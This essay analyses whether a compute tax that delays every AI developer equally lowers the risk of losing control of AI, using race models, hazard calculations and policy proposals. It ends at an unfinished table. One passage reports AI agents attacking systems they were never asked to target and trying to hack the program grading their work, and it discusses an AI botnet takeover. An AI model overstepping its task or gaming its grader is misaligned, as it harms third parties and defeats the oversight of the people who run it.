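# Does a tax that slows all AI developers equally lower catastrophic risk?

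## What a tax on every AI developer does, and why time might matter

A tax on AI development makes it more expensive to build more capable AI systems. The usual candidate is a tax on *compute*, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. When compute is more expensive, developers do fewer or smaller training runs, so each new level of capability arrives later. The simplest version to analyse is a *uniform tax*, which delays every developer by the same number of months.

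Suppose three companies are on course to build an AI that can do all the work of a software engineer: the first in March 2028, the second in June and the third in December. Under a uniform tax that costs them a year, they get there in March, June and December 2029, and they reach every later milestone a year late as well. The same company comes first, with the same three-month lead. Is a catastrophe any less likely? (Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.)

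One quick answer is that the tax doesn't change the risk. Races are dangerous because developers skimp on safety to get ahead of each other, and the tax leaves each of them with as much reason to skimp as before. Another is that the tax lowers the risk, because people will use an extra year to get better at making AI safe. Each answer follows from its own assumptions, and a small mathematical model helps to identify the assumption on which they differ.

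### A race with no calendar in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out an early *race model*, a mathematical model in which developers compete to build an advanced AI first and trade speed against safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety slows it by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. The project succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise ends in disaster for everybody.

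Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than a win by an equally careful rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

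With three teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1.5, the formula gives a disaster probability of 50 percent. The probability falls to 25 percent if a merger leaves two teams, and rises to 70 percent with five teams. Halving the enmity among three teams reduces it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. It is 62.5 percent when each of the three teams knows its own capability, and about 63 percent when every team knows everyone's.

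Armstrong and colleagues' model has no dates in it, and they do not discuss a tax, but a uniform one can be added by subtracting the same amount from every team's capability. Every score then falls by that amount and the ranking stays the same. The advantage a team gains by cutting safety is still ε/μ, so each team picks the same safety level *s* and the probability of disaster does not change. The result also holds when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety then depends on its gap over the second team, which a uniform tax preserves.

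A uniform tax, by definition, changes neither μ, the range over which teams differ, nor *n*, the number of teams. A tax that cut every team's capability by the same *proportion* would shrink μ. Precautions would then count for more in deciding who wins, so teams would take fewer of them. Halving μ in the three-team example raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent. A tax that drove one team out of the race would lower the risk by lowering *n*.

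Armstrong and colleagues mention duration once, in their conclusion, where it does not support the case for delay. If a race takes some time, they write, each team cuts its precautions a little in response to the others until they all reach the equilibrium. Their calculation skips this process and considers only the equilibrium. In a race that had not yet reached it, extra months could give teams time to cut their precautions further.

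### What has to happen during the extra year

Delay is useful only if safety knowledge improves while the developers wait. *Safety knowledge* here means methods for aligning AI models with what their developers intend, for understanding what goes on inside them, and for testing and containing them. *Exogenous safety progress* is growth in this knowledge that happens over time, whatever the developers in the race do. It might come from university researchers working on interpretability, or from a government institute that gets better at testing models.

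To include this in the model, we can multiply the probability of disaster, (1 − *s*), by a term *m* that starts at 1 and falls as general safety methods improve. If *m* falls to two thirds during the taxed year, then at a safety level of one half the risk drops from 50 to 33 percent, even though no team has changed its behaviour or its place in the race. This extension is an illustration and does not come from Armstrong and colleagues. It also assumes that each team's precautions stay fixed, but competing teams may change theirs.

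A compute tax may also slow safety progress, because a developer's safety researchers use the same chips as everyone else in the company and their experiments become more expensive too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a race model in which safety knowledge accumulates, and assumes that half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated safety compute. The other half rises and falls with the share of compute that a lab gives to safety research. If that share and the productivity of research stay constant, safety knowledge in the model depends only on how much time has passed, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each level of capability. Nobody has measured the actual split.

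### Hazard, and how it turns into a probability

Catastrophe may be possible throughout AI development, so a single probability of disaster at the end is too crude for analyzing delay. The standard tool is the *hazard*, the rate per month at which the catastrophe occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe within that period is 1 − e^(−*H*).

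Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example in which a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, and so a probability of catastrophe of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly under 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none has happened already. Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are small, but the gap grows as they increase. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability to 50 percent, whereas halving the probability would give 37.5 percent.

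The same reduction in hazard therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by different amounts depending on the starting level. Reducing cumulative hazard by 0.1 lowers the risk from 75 to about 72 percent if the hazard starts at 1.39, and from 11 to 2 percent if it starts at 0.12. Someone who thinks the danger is already overwhelming will expect a modest delay to change the risk only slightly, even if they agree with a more optimistic person about how much hazard the delay removes.

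### Danger from staying, danger from moving

Delay affects two kinds of hazard differently. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the race model's three authors, distinguished them in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State hazard* accrues with each month that a model of a given capability exists. Gan explains that a model in service may at any point do something its makers did not want, so each further month of operation adds another chance of harm. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. One of a certain size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year in which it can happen. *Step hazard* accrues with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes, because a newly trained and stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. Gan compares the two to the dangers of mountaineering, where some of the risk comes with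 each day spent high up and some with each stretch climbed.

If safety knowledge doesn't grow, delay can't lower the risk, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. Whether delay helps therefore depends on how much of the later danger the extra months of learning remove.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce later hazard to lower the overall risk. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the *takeoff period*, the stretch between an AI that automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That figure is the group's judgement, not a measurement. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Suppose all developers wait a year at the start of that period, while existing models carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month,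 a figure chosen only for illustration. The wait adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard. If nobody learns anything, the risk rises from 75 to about 78 percent. If a year's learning removes a third of the hazard in the period ahead, the risk falls to about 65 percent. The break-even point is a reduction of roughly 9 percent in later hazard, so a year of safety research that achieves less would leave the world worse off than no delay.

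That example puts the whole year of waiting at the start, when models are weakest, which fits a tax that delays every later milestone by exactly a year. A tax that slows the rise in capability also adds months at higher levels, where each month of exposure may carry more risk, so the delay must bring larger benefits to offset it. In the general form of Gan's race model, a month of delay can likewise raise or lower cumulative hazard, depending on the numbers used.

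### Less risk, and at what price

People often confuse the question of whether delay lowers the risk of catastrophe with the question of whether the reduction is worth what the delay sacrifices. Someone may accept that a year's delay would cut the risk by a percentage point and still oppose it, because it would also hold back medical research and higher incomes. Someone else may think the delay well worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only a tenth as much. They agree about the risk but disagree about how to value what the delay would hold back.

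Gan's paper on risk ceilings reports the reduction in risk and the loss to customers separately, without converting one into the other. In its scenario, a lab does safety research before developing more capable models and puts all its spare compute into safety throughout. This policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years, and all of the value over the first two years. The policy governs how a lab divides its compute, and a tax would not by itself push a lab to spend the delay on safety. The question about risk comes first, because if delay does not lower the risk, there is no benefit to weigh against the loss to customers.

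### Who proposes to tax AI, and why

Very little of the current debate about taxing AI concerns catastrophe. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. The stated aims are to raise revenue, make companies pay a fair share and cover what data centres cost their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power; they do not include lowering the risk of losing control of AI.

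Bills in the US Congress to tax AI are mostly about jobs. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that House members Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee propose an excise tax on major AI companies. It would fall either on the value of *tokens*, the small units of data that language models process, or on revenue from AI services, whichever brings in more. The rate would be 2 percent on tokens or 3 percent on revenue while unemployment is at 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment. The proceeds would pay for jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. Bill Gates has called for a tax on tokens and robots because he thinks the present system encourages employers to replace people with machines.

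Some AI taxes are designed not to slow development. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing only the final use of AI services, to avoid distorting AI development. It compares this with a tax on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that chips perform, and counts the FLOP tax's high risk to innovation against it. For anyone who wants to delay the frontier, however, slowing innovation would be the purpose of the tax. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes more generally that a tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow anything down. A government that wanted the delay would therefore have to accept less revenue.

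Some discussions of AI taxes mention slowing AI. Business Report, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, lists slowing automation among the goals on which supporters of a compute tax disagree, but slowing the spread of AI through workplaces is different from delaying more capable models. Faivre and Cen, two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, come closer to discussing such a delay in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They count systemic risks from rapid frontier development among the harms a tax might address, alongside environmental pressure and the displacement of workers. They also caution that a tax has to match the harm it is meant to reduce.

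The closest example of a tax meant to buy time comes from Estonia, where Tanel Tammet, a professor of applied artificial intelligence at Tallinn University of Technology, proposed a tax on AI chips in September 2026. The business newspaper Äripäev presented it as a measure that could affect the pace of development and ease the economic and social problems that AI causes. Tammet and Meelis Kull, a professor at the University of Tartu, want to slow work on the most capable systems without restricting the wider use of AI. In ERR News' *Estonian scientists say AI development should be slowed down*, Tammet says the reason is to reduce the major risk and buy "time to do something about it". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar case for controlling the pace of frontier development, but his case doesn't depend on a tax.

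The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes taxing AI compute. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* makes four objections. Two are that labour's share of national income is falling far too slowly to erode the tax base and that mass unemployment is very unlikely, neither of which bears on catastrophic risk. Another is that the tax would hold back productivity at a time when the Congressional Budget Office expects growth of only 1.4 percent a year to 2035. That is a real cost to consider in deciding whether a delay is worthwhile.

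The remaining objection is that a tax in one country may not slow all developers equally. ITIF argues that if the United States taxes compute, investment will move to places such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, and global AI development will continue at much the same pace. In the race model, the tax would then delay some teams and not others, which could change their order. ITIF doesn't estimate how much investment would leave, so its claim that global progress would barely slow is a conjecture, though a reasonable concern. A government can also tax companies that build abroad. *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, in The Straits Times, reports that President Trump threatened in November 2026 to impose "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details, and his aim was to get the data centres built at home.

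## The case that equal delay lowers risk

The case for slowing every AI developer depends on what people would do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the campaigners who called for a pause in 2023 had no good answer to that question, because models then could not act coherently in the world and had little capacity to deceive or manipulate people. He compares slowing down to study the dangers of those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He therefore believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time to improve alignment.

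Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that developers need this time. Since about the summer, AI models have done much more of the work of building their successors, and he fears that AI could advance too quickly for people to understand and control it. Around the same time, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and they also tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that a more capable swarm with the same faults could be catastrophic. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

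A model with uncorrected faults can do more harm as its abilities grow, so developers need to correct the faults before the abilities arrive. Delay gives them more time to do this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the work Amodei has in mind: "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability and more time for testing. He doesn't estimate how much risk a year of this work would remove.

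Amodei wants developers to coordinate the delay so that they can do the work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A uniform tax has the same attraction. No company loses its place by paying it, and companies might accept it more readily than a pause that only one of them observes. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legislation that would include a speed limit. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

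### How much time, and by what means

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes four options for the American government. It could order a temporary pause, for example by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. It could set minimum shares of compute for certain uses, such as 70 percent for serving customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the companies must publish. It could forbid companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after its training ended. Or it could limit risk directly by requiring each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors, below, say, 1 percent a month.

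The group mentions taxes only as one of several incentives a government might use and doesn't recommend them, but its reasons for wanting delay also apply to a tax. Slower development allows more safety work during the takeoff period and gives the rest of society longer to react. The important difference is that minimum shares would move chips from capability research to safety research, whereas a tax would leave developers with fewer chips and no obligation to use them for safety.

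The group also sees a political advantage in treating all companies alike. It would prefer limits on risk if assessors could administer them well, but a malicious government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked. Limits on compute are harder to abuse this way because they apply equally to every frontier company.

The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down on its own for about a year without losing its lead over China. It estimates that lead at four to eight months, but expects that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The group recommends a much longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

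Amodei and the AI Futures Project therefore agree that more time lowers risk but disagree about how much is needed. Lifland (2026), writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligent AI, even if AI models speed up the research. He also projects that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by only about 3.5 to 5 months. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

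### A model of the takeoff period

Whether a year is enough depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes, and neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a number. In a paper on risk ceilings, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this number explicitly for one developer during a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed. The model includes delay but not a tax, and it has four parts.

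The developer's compute, *K*, doubles every six months, so it grows eightfold over the 18 months. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its compute for research to make models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The pace of capability is the rate at which *F* rises each month:

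pace = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

Here *x* is the research share, so *xK* is the compute that goes into capability research. The square root means that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. φ(*F*) is the productivity of research when the developer's best model has capability *F*. It rises tenfold between the start and the end, because better models are better at AI research. Eightfold growth in compute makes research 2.8 times as fast, and the tenfold rise in productivity brings the total to about 28 times. Progress is therefore slow for a year and then very fast, and the developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

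Gan's measure of safety knowledge, *S*, starts at 0 and multiplies every hazard by e^(−*S*), so a stock of 0.69 halves the hazard and a stock of 1.39 quarters it. The *safety yield* is the amount a month of research adds to *S* when safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute. Gan sets it at 0.086. Since e^(−0.086) is about 0.917, each month of research at that share cuts all later hazard by about 8.3 percent. More compute for safety speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. Giving safety research all of the developer's compute, 20 times its usual share, would make learning only 2.7 times as fast.

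The last part is the hazard, λ, which depends on the other three:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e^(−*S*)

The term *h*(*F*) is the state hazard per month at capability *F*, and *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying *k*(*F*) by the pace turns it into a monthly figure. Both are the hazards without safety knowledge, and the factor e^(−*S*) reduces them in the same proportion.

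At the end of the full-speed takeoff, state hazard would be 2.82 a month without safety knowledge and step hazard would be the same, for a total of 5.64. After 18 months of research at the usual share, *S* has reached 1.55, so the hazard is 0.212 times that total, or about 1.2 a month. A month at that level would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start of the takeoff, the hazard is only 0.0047 a month. Because the danger is heavily concentrated at the end, a developer that begins to learn early has a long time to prepare for it.

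### What one month of waiting is worth

Suppose the developer stops improving its models for a short time, then resumes at the same pace through each level of capability. Whether the wait lowers the risk depends on three quantities: *m*, the amount safety knowledge grows each month during the wait; *A*, the total hazard that would accrue from now to the end of the takeoff period if nobody waited; and *w*, the hazard of standing still, which is only state hazard because capability isn't rising.

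A month of research removes a fraction of roughly *m* from all the hazard still ahead, a saving of *mA*. The month itself costs *w*. The *value of a month*, *v*, is the difference:

*v* = *mA* − *w*

The value is measured in cumulative hazard. Gan notes that the condition for a positive value already appears in work by Binder and by Bostrom, and adds an exact version for longer pauses.

At the start of Gan's scenario, *m* is 0.0861 and *A* is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The hazard of standing still is 0.00235, half of the initial 0.0047, because Gan assumes that state and step hazard are equal at full speed. The month of delay removes 0.1194 from the cumulative hazard and adds 0.0024, a net reduction of about 0.117. This lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

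A month of delay lowers the risk when *m* is greater than *w*/*A*. At the start, *w*/*A* is 0.00235 divided by 1.386, or about 0.17 percent a month, so safety research has to remove only about 2 percent of later hazard in a year for the delay to help. The monthly yield in Gan's scenario is about fifty times the minimum. *w*/*A* rises as models become more dangerous and less hazard remains ahead, so late in the takeoff period waiting can add to the risk.

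The minimum does not depend on the estimate that the full-speed risk is 75 percent. An estimate of 25 percent would divide both *w* and *A* by about 4.8 and leave their ratio unchanged. The minimum does depend on the kind of hazard and how it is distributed. Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range, which makes staying at the bottom look safe. If the danger were spread evenly over the range, the minimum would rise to about 0.6 percent a month, and if all of it were also state hazard, to about 1.2 percent. Both figures extend Gan's calculation, and even the larger one is only a seventh of the yield in the scenario.

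It is therefore fairly easy to make a convincing case that a delay at the start of the takeoff period would lower risk. If a year of research would remove 15 percent of later hazard, a delay at that point should lower the risk under any of these assumptions. How much it would lower the risk is much harder to establish.

### A year's delay, worked through

Suppose the developer waits 12 months at the start of the takeoff period while safety research continues with its usual share of compute. Gan also assumes that compute doesn't grow during that year, so development resumes where it left off. Every milestone then arrives 12 months late, as it would under a uniform tax.

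Safety knowledge grows by 12 times 0.0861, or 1.03, during the year. That multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), about 0.356, and reduces the hazard ahead from 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting itself adds 0.018. It would add 0.028 if the hazard of standing still remained at 0.00235 a month, but that hazard falls as researchers learn. The cumulative hazard is therefore 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

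The fall from 75 to 40 percent is an input to the model, not a finding. Both numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example" and stressed its uncertainty about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan took both percentages as given and solved for the safety yield that connects them, which is 0.086. Any other pair of percentages would have produced a different yield, and the model would have reproduced that pair just as exactly.

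The calculation still shows that anyone who accepts both judgments must believe that safety researchers, with today's modest share of compute, would remove a twelfth of all the remaining danger from future AI models each month. Nobody has measured how much they remove. Amodei's claim that current models have made safety research far more productive is a reason to expect faster progress than a few years ago, but it isn't an estimate of how much danger the research removes.

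Gan also applies the 40 percent to a different event from the one it was estimated for. The AI Futures Project estimated it for a regime in which independent assessors limit each company's risk, and expected that regime to do more than add time. Companies would have reason to use safer and more expensive designs, monitor their models more closely, and withdraw a model that misbehaved. Gan attributes the whole improvement to a 12-month pause, and says that this is a modelling assumption. If some of the improvement came from the other measures, the yield is too high, and a tax, which would require none of them, would achieve less than the example suggests. The AI Futures Project has since changed its mind about the regime. Lifland now argues for limits on research compute and, for the time being, against pacing based on risk assessments.

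### What developers do with their compute during the delay

In Gan's scenario, half of the usual learning depends on the share of compute that safety research receives, so the same 12 months can yield very different amounts of learning.

If the developer moves all its capability-research compute into safety during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. If it keeps safety at its usual 5 percent, the risk falls to 40 percent. If it gives all its compute to customers, it learns at half the usual speed, and the same formula gives a risk of about 57 percent. The pause lowers the risk in all three cases, by about 18 to 60 points.

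A tax doesn't push developers towards the best case, because they can divide their remaining compute as they like. In the model, a tax that shrank every use of compute in proportion would not slow learning, because learning depends only on how compute is divided. In reality it probably would, at least for experiments that need large models. The 57 percent figure is a useful guide to how bad this could be, because it is for a year in which dedicated safety compute disappears and researchers learn only what they can without it.

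A tax on compute would slow its growth because developers would buy fewer chips. In this respect a tax is closer than an actual pause to Gan's calculation, which assumes that compute stops growing during the pause. Companies that pause research can keep buying chips, and with compute doubling every six months, they would have four times as much after a year. They could then develop AI faster than before the pause. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute could pile up under an international agreement and fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

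A real tax would probably not produce all of its delay at the start, however. Gan's paper on racing includes a case in which a rule slows every lab by cutting its capability research to 7.7 percent of compute. The takeoff then lasts 30 months instead of 18, with the extra months spread over it, and the risk falls from 75 to 47 percent. This is a somewhat smaller drop than the pause produces with the same added time.

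### How the result changes with the safety yield

Nobody knows the yield, so the table varies it, using figures from Gan's racing paper. The pause is again 12 months at the start, with safety research at its usual share. Gan keeps the underlying dangers, *h* and *k*, the same in every row. A higher yield therefore lowers the risk at full speed too, because developers learn more during the 18 months when they aren't waiting.

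| Safety yield per month | Later hazard removed by one month of research | Risk at full speed | Risk after a 12-month pause | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 6 percent | 86 percent | 60 percent | 26 points |
| 0.086 | 8 percent | 75 percent | 40 percent | 35 points |
| 0.108 | 10 percent | 63 percent | 25 percent | 38 points |
| 0.129 | 12 percent | 51 percent | 15 percent | 36 points |
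| 0.172 | 16 percent | 32 percent | 6 percent | 26 points |

A year's pause lowers the risk by at least 26 points in every row. The largest fall is in the middle of the table, because researchers learn less during the pause when the yield is low, and when it is high they learn so much at full speed that less danger remains for the pause to remove. So delay does not lower risk by the most percentage points under the most optimistic assumptions about safety research. In the last row, however, it brings the risk down to a level some people might call small.

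The table helps to explain the dispute between Amodei and Lifland. Anyone who believes that a slowdown of a year or so can make the risk very small has to expect research to be about twice as productive as in Gan's scenario, or the danger to be much lower to begin with. At the scenario's level of productivity, Gan's formula gives a risk of 18 percent after a two-year pause and between 8 and 9 percent after three years. The risk never falls below 2.7 percent, however long the pause lasts, because existing models remain slightly dangerous until researchers learn how to make them safe. Lifland's "many years" is therefore what one would expect from the AI Futures Project's own percentages.

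All the yields in the table are high, since the lowest is three quarters of the one that Gan fitted to the group's judgments. Much lower yields are possible. If the full-speed risk is 75 percent and each month of research during the pause adds only 0.01 to safety knowledge, which removes about 1 percent of later hazard, the same formula gives a risk of between 71 and 72 percent after a year's delay. With 0.02 a month the risk is 67 percent, and with no learning it rises to almost 76 percent. A yield of 0.01 is six times the minimum at which delay helps, but a year's delay then lowers the risk by less than four points, so someone could accept the entire argument for delay and still conclude that a year of it would achieve very little.

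### Why the risk does not fall in a straight line

Informal arguments for delay sometimes assume that each extra month lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points. If a year's delay lowers it from 75 to 40 percent, each month lowers it by about 2.9 points. That is a reasonable approximation for the first year in Gan's scenario, where the first month lowers the risk by 3 points and the twelfth by about 2.5.

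The straight line fails beyond the first year. It would bring the risk to zero after 26 months, when Gan's formula still gives about 16 percent, and would make the probability negative after that. The line fails because each month of research removes a proportion of the remaining danger, not a fixed amount, and so achieves less than the month before.

The straight line also leaves out the effect of the starting risk. Three people might agree that a year's delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 63 percent, as it does in Gan's scenario, but disagree about the risk at full speed. The delay would lower a risk of 25 percent to 10, one of 75 percent to 40, and one of 95 percent to 67. These are falls of 15, 35 and 28 points, so the benefit is largest for the middle estimate. At a constant 2.9 points a month, the fall would be about 35 points for all three, and the lowest estimate would become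 negative.

A model with a fixed gain per month also builds in its conclusion, because it leaves out the danger of waiting and so time always helps. In Gan's model, *w* can exceed *mA*, and whether it does depends on facts about research and existing AI models that people can argue over. That is a better reason to prefer Gan's model than its exponential curve, which is itself an assumption. Safety research might produce nothing for years and then solve a large part of the problem at once, in which case neither a straight line nor a smooth curve would describe the value of a month.

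### What the numbers rest on

Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not as estimates, and the 75 percent is high compared with other forecasts. Gan cites the group Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5 and 10 percent. These forecasts don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the AI Futures Project's figure, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the starting risk is lower, the delay lowers it by fewer percentage points, as in the 25 percent example, but the minimum yield at which delay helps stays the same.

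Both of Gan's papers are working papers produced with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the drafts under Gan's direction. Gan says he checked all of the output. The calculations for a single month and for the 12-month pause are correct, and readers can check them with a calculator. The figures for the risk at full speed under different yields, and for the rule that cuts research to 7.7 percent, come from computations that are harder to verify by hand.

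The model includes danger only until AI outperforms top human experts. Gan follows the AI Futures Project in using this cutoff, and suggests it may be justified because such an AI, if still under human control, could help align its successors. If the danger continued past that point, early learning could reduce more of it, so the value of a month at the start would be higher than 0.117, provided that what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much more capable ones.

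Gan assumes that knowledge from the first month of the takeoff period protects against the last and most dangerous models as well as it does against the first. This is a strong assumption, because three quarters of the danger comes from the upper half of the capability range. If much of the knowledge became obsolete as models changed, a delay at the start would remove less hazard, and Gan allows for this in an extension of the model. Gan also treats the yield of safety research as constant, which is a simplification because stronger models might make the research more productive. The AI Futures Project expects them to, so it would rather have the extra months late in the takeoff period.

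The model in the paper on risk ceilings also leaves out how competing developers would respond, because its developer has no rivals and follows whatever rule the regulator sets. This omission matters less for a uniform tax than for a rule that binds one company, but developers who felt safer might still take more risks.

Gan's finding that waiting adds little risk depends on the assumption that the models in use at the start of the takeoff period are nearly harmless. Gan gives these models, which can already do all the work of a software engineer, a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, or a less than 3 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. Amodei's fear of a botnet within 6 to 12 months suggests that such models could do a great deal of damage, although a botnet would not by itself be an irreversible loss of human control, the only catastrophe Gan counts. If safety research is productive,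 waiting can lower the risk even if existing models are more dangerous than Gan assumes. At a yield of 0.086, waiting at the start would lower the risk unless existing models had a state hazard above 0.119 a month, about fifty times Gan's figure. At a yield of 0.01, the limit is 0.014 a month, or six times Gan's figure.

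## The case that delay adds risk

In Gan's scenario, a year of waiting adds almost no risk because the models that exist at the start are nearly harmless. Opponents of delay, however, think a tax that slows AI development by a year would add a year of exposure to dangerous models already in use. They argue it would also add a year of exposure to nuclear arsenals and to laboratories that can engineer viruses, when a well-aligned superintelligence might have protected people from both.

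### More months at each level of capability

Suppose that safety research achieves nothing. The cumulative hazard of the takeoff period is then

*H* = ∫ *h*(*F*) × *t*′(*F*) d*F* + ∫ *k*(*F*) d*F*

Both integrals run over capability, from *F* = 0 to *F* = 1, and *t*′(*F*) is how many months the developer spends per unit of capability around level *F*. State hazard, on the left, grows with the time spent at each level, while step hazard, on the right, doesn't depend on speed.

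For example, suppose the whole climb carries a step hazard of 0.6, and the models in use during it add an average state hazard of 0.05 a month. A 12-month climb has a cumulative hazard of 1.2, or a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. A 24-month climb has a cumulative hazard of 1.8, or an 83 percent chance.

Gan proves that when safety research produces very little knowledge or none, any constant limit that cuts capability research's share of compute raises the risk. A rule that cuts this share to 7.7 percent adds 12 months to the takeoff period, and if nobody learns anything in that time, it raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80 percent. Gan also tests a rule that makes developers do their research with models from 21 months earlier. It causes the same 12-month delay but raises the risk by 16.8 points, because it slows development most near the end, when the models are most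 dangerous.

Delay can add risk even while safety knowledge grows. In Gan's example, models are equally dangerous at every level of capability, upgrades carry no step hazard, and knowledge grows at a steady rate. The hazard in any month then depends only on the date, so slowing down makes no month safer and adds more hazardous months at the end.

With a state hazard of 0.02 a month and the safety yield of 0.086 from Gan's scenario, an 18-month takeoff has a cumulative hazard of 0.183, or a 17 percent risk. Stretching it to 30 months raises the hazard to 0.215 and the risk to 19 percent. Because researchers keep learning, a model at month 30 is only about a third as dangerous as it was at month 18. But a developer that finished at month 18 would have avoided the risk of the last 12 months.

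Supporters of delay can answer that these are special cases. Even modest learning reverses the no-learning result when the delay comes at the start, as the value-of-a-month formula showed. The constant-danger example assumes that an AI outperforming every human expert is no more dangerous than one that writes software. In Gan's main scenario, state hazard rises about 1,200-fold over the takeoff period before accounting for safety knowledge, so delay postpones the most dangerous models until researchers know more. The constant-danger example also assumes that the danger stops when the takeoff period ends. If the danger continued afterwards and kept falling as knowledge grew, the date when takeoff ended would make no difference to the total danger.

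Gan also separates the effects of knowledge and exposure for a developer that slows its research slightly from full speed. An extra month gained this way reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and increases it by about 0.026 through exposure. If the takeoff period lasted 9 months instead of 18, the increase from exposure would be 0.064, because the same danger would be concentrated in less time, while the benefit of knowledge would barely change. So people who expect a fast takeoff should give the exposure argument more weight, although in Gan's calibration the benefit of knowledge is larger even with a 9-month takeoff.

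### When waiting stops paying

The balance between learning and exposure changes as models improve. The table shows the effect of stopping for one month at different dates on Gan's full-speed path, with safety research at its usual 5 percent of compute. Gan gives the starting value and the date when the effect reaches zero. The other rows follow from his formulas.

| Month of the takeoff period | Later hazard removed by a month of learning | Hazard of standing still for a month | Value of the month |
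|---|---|---|---|
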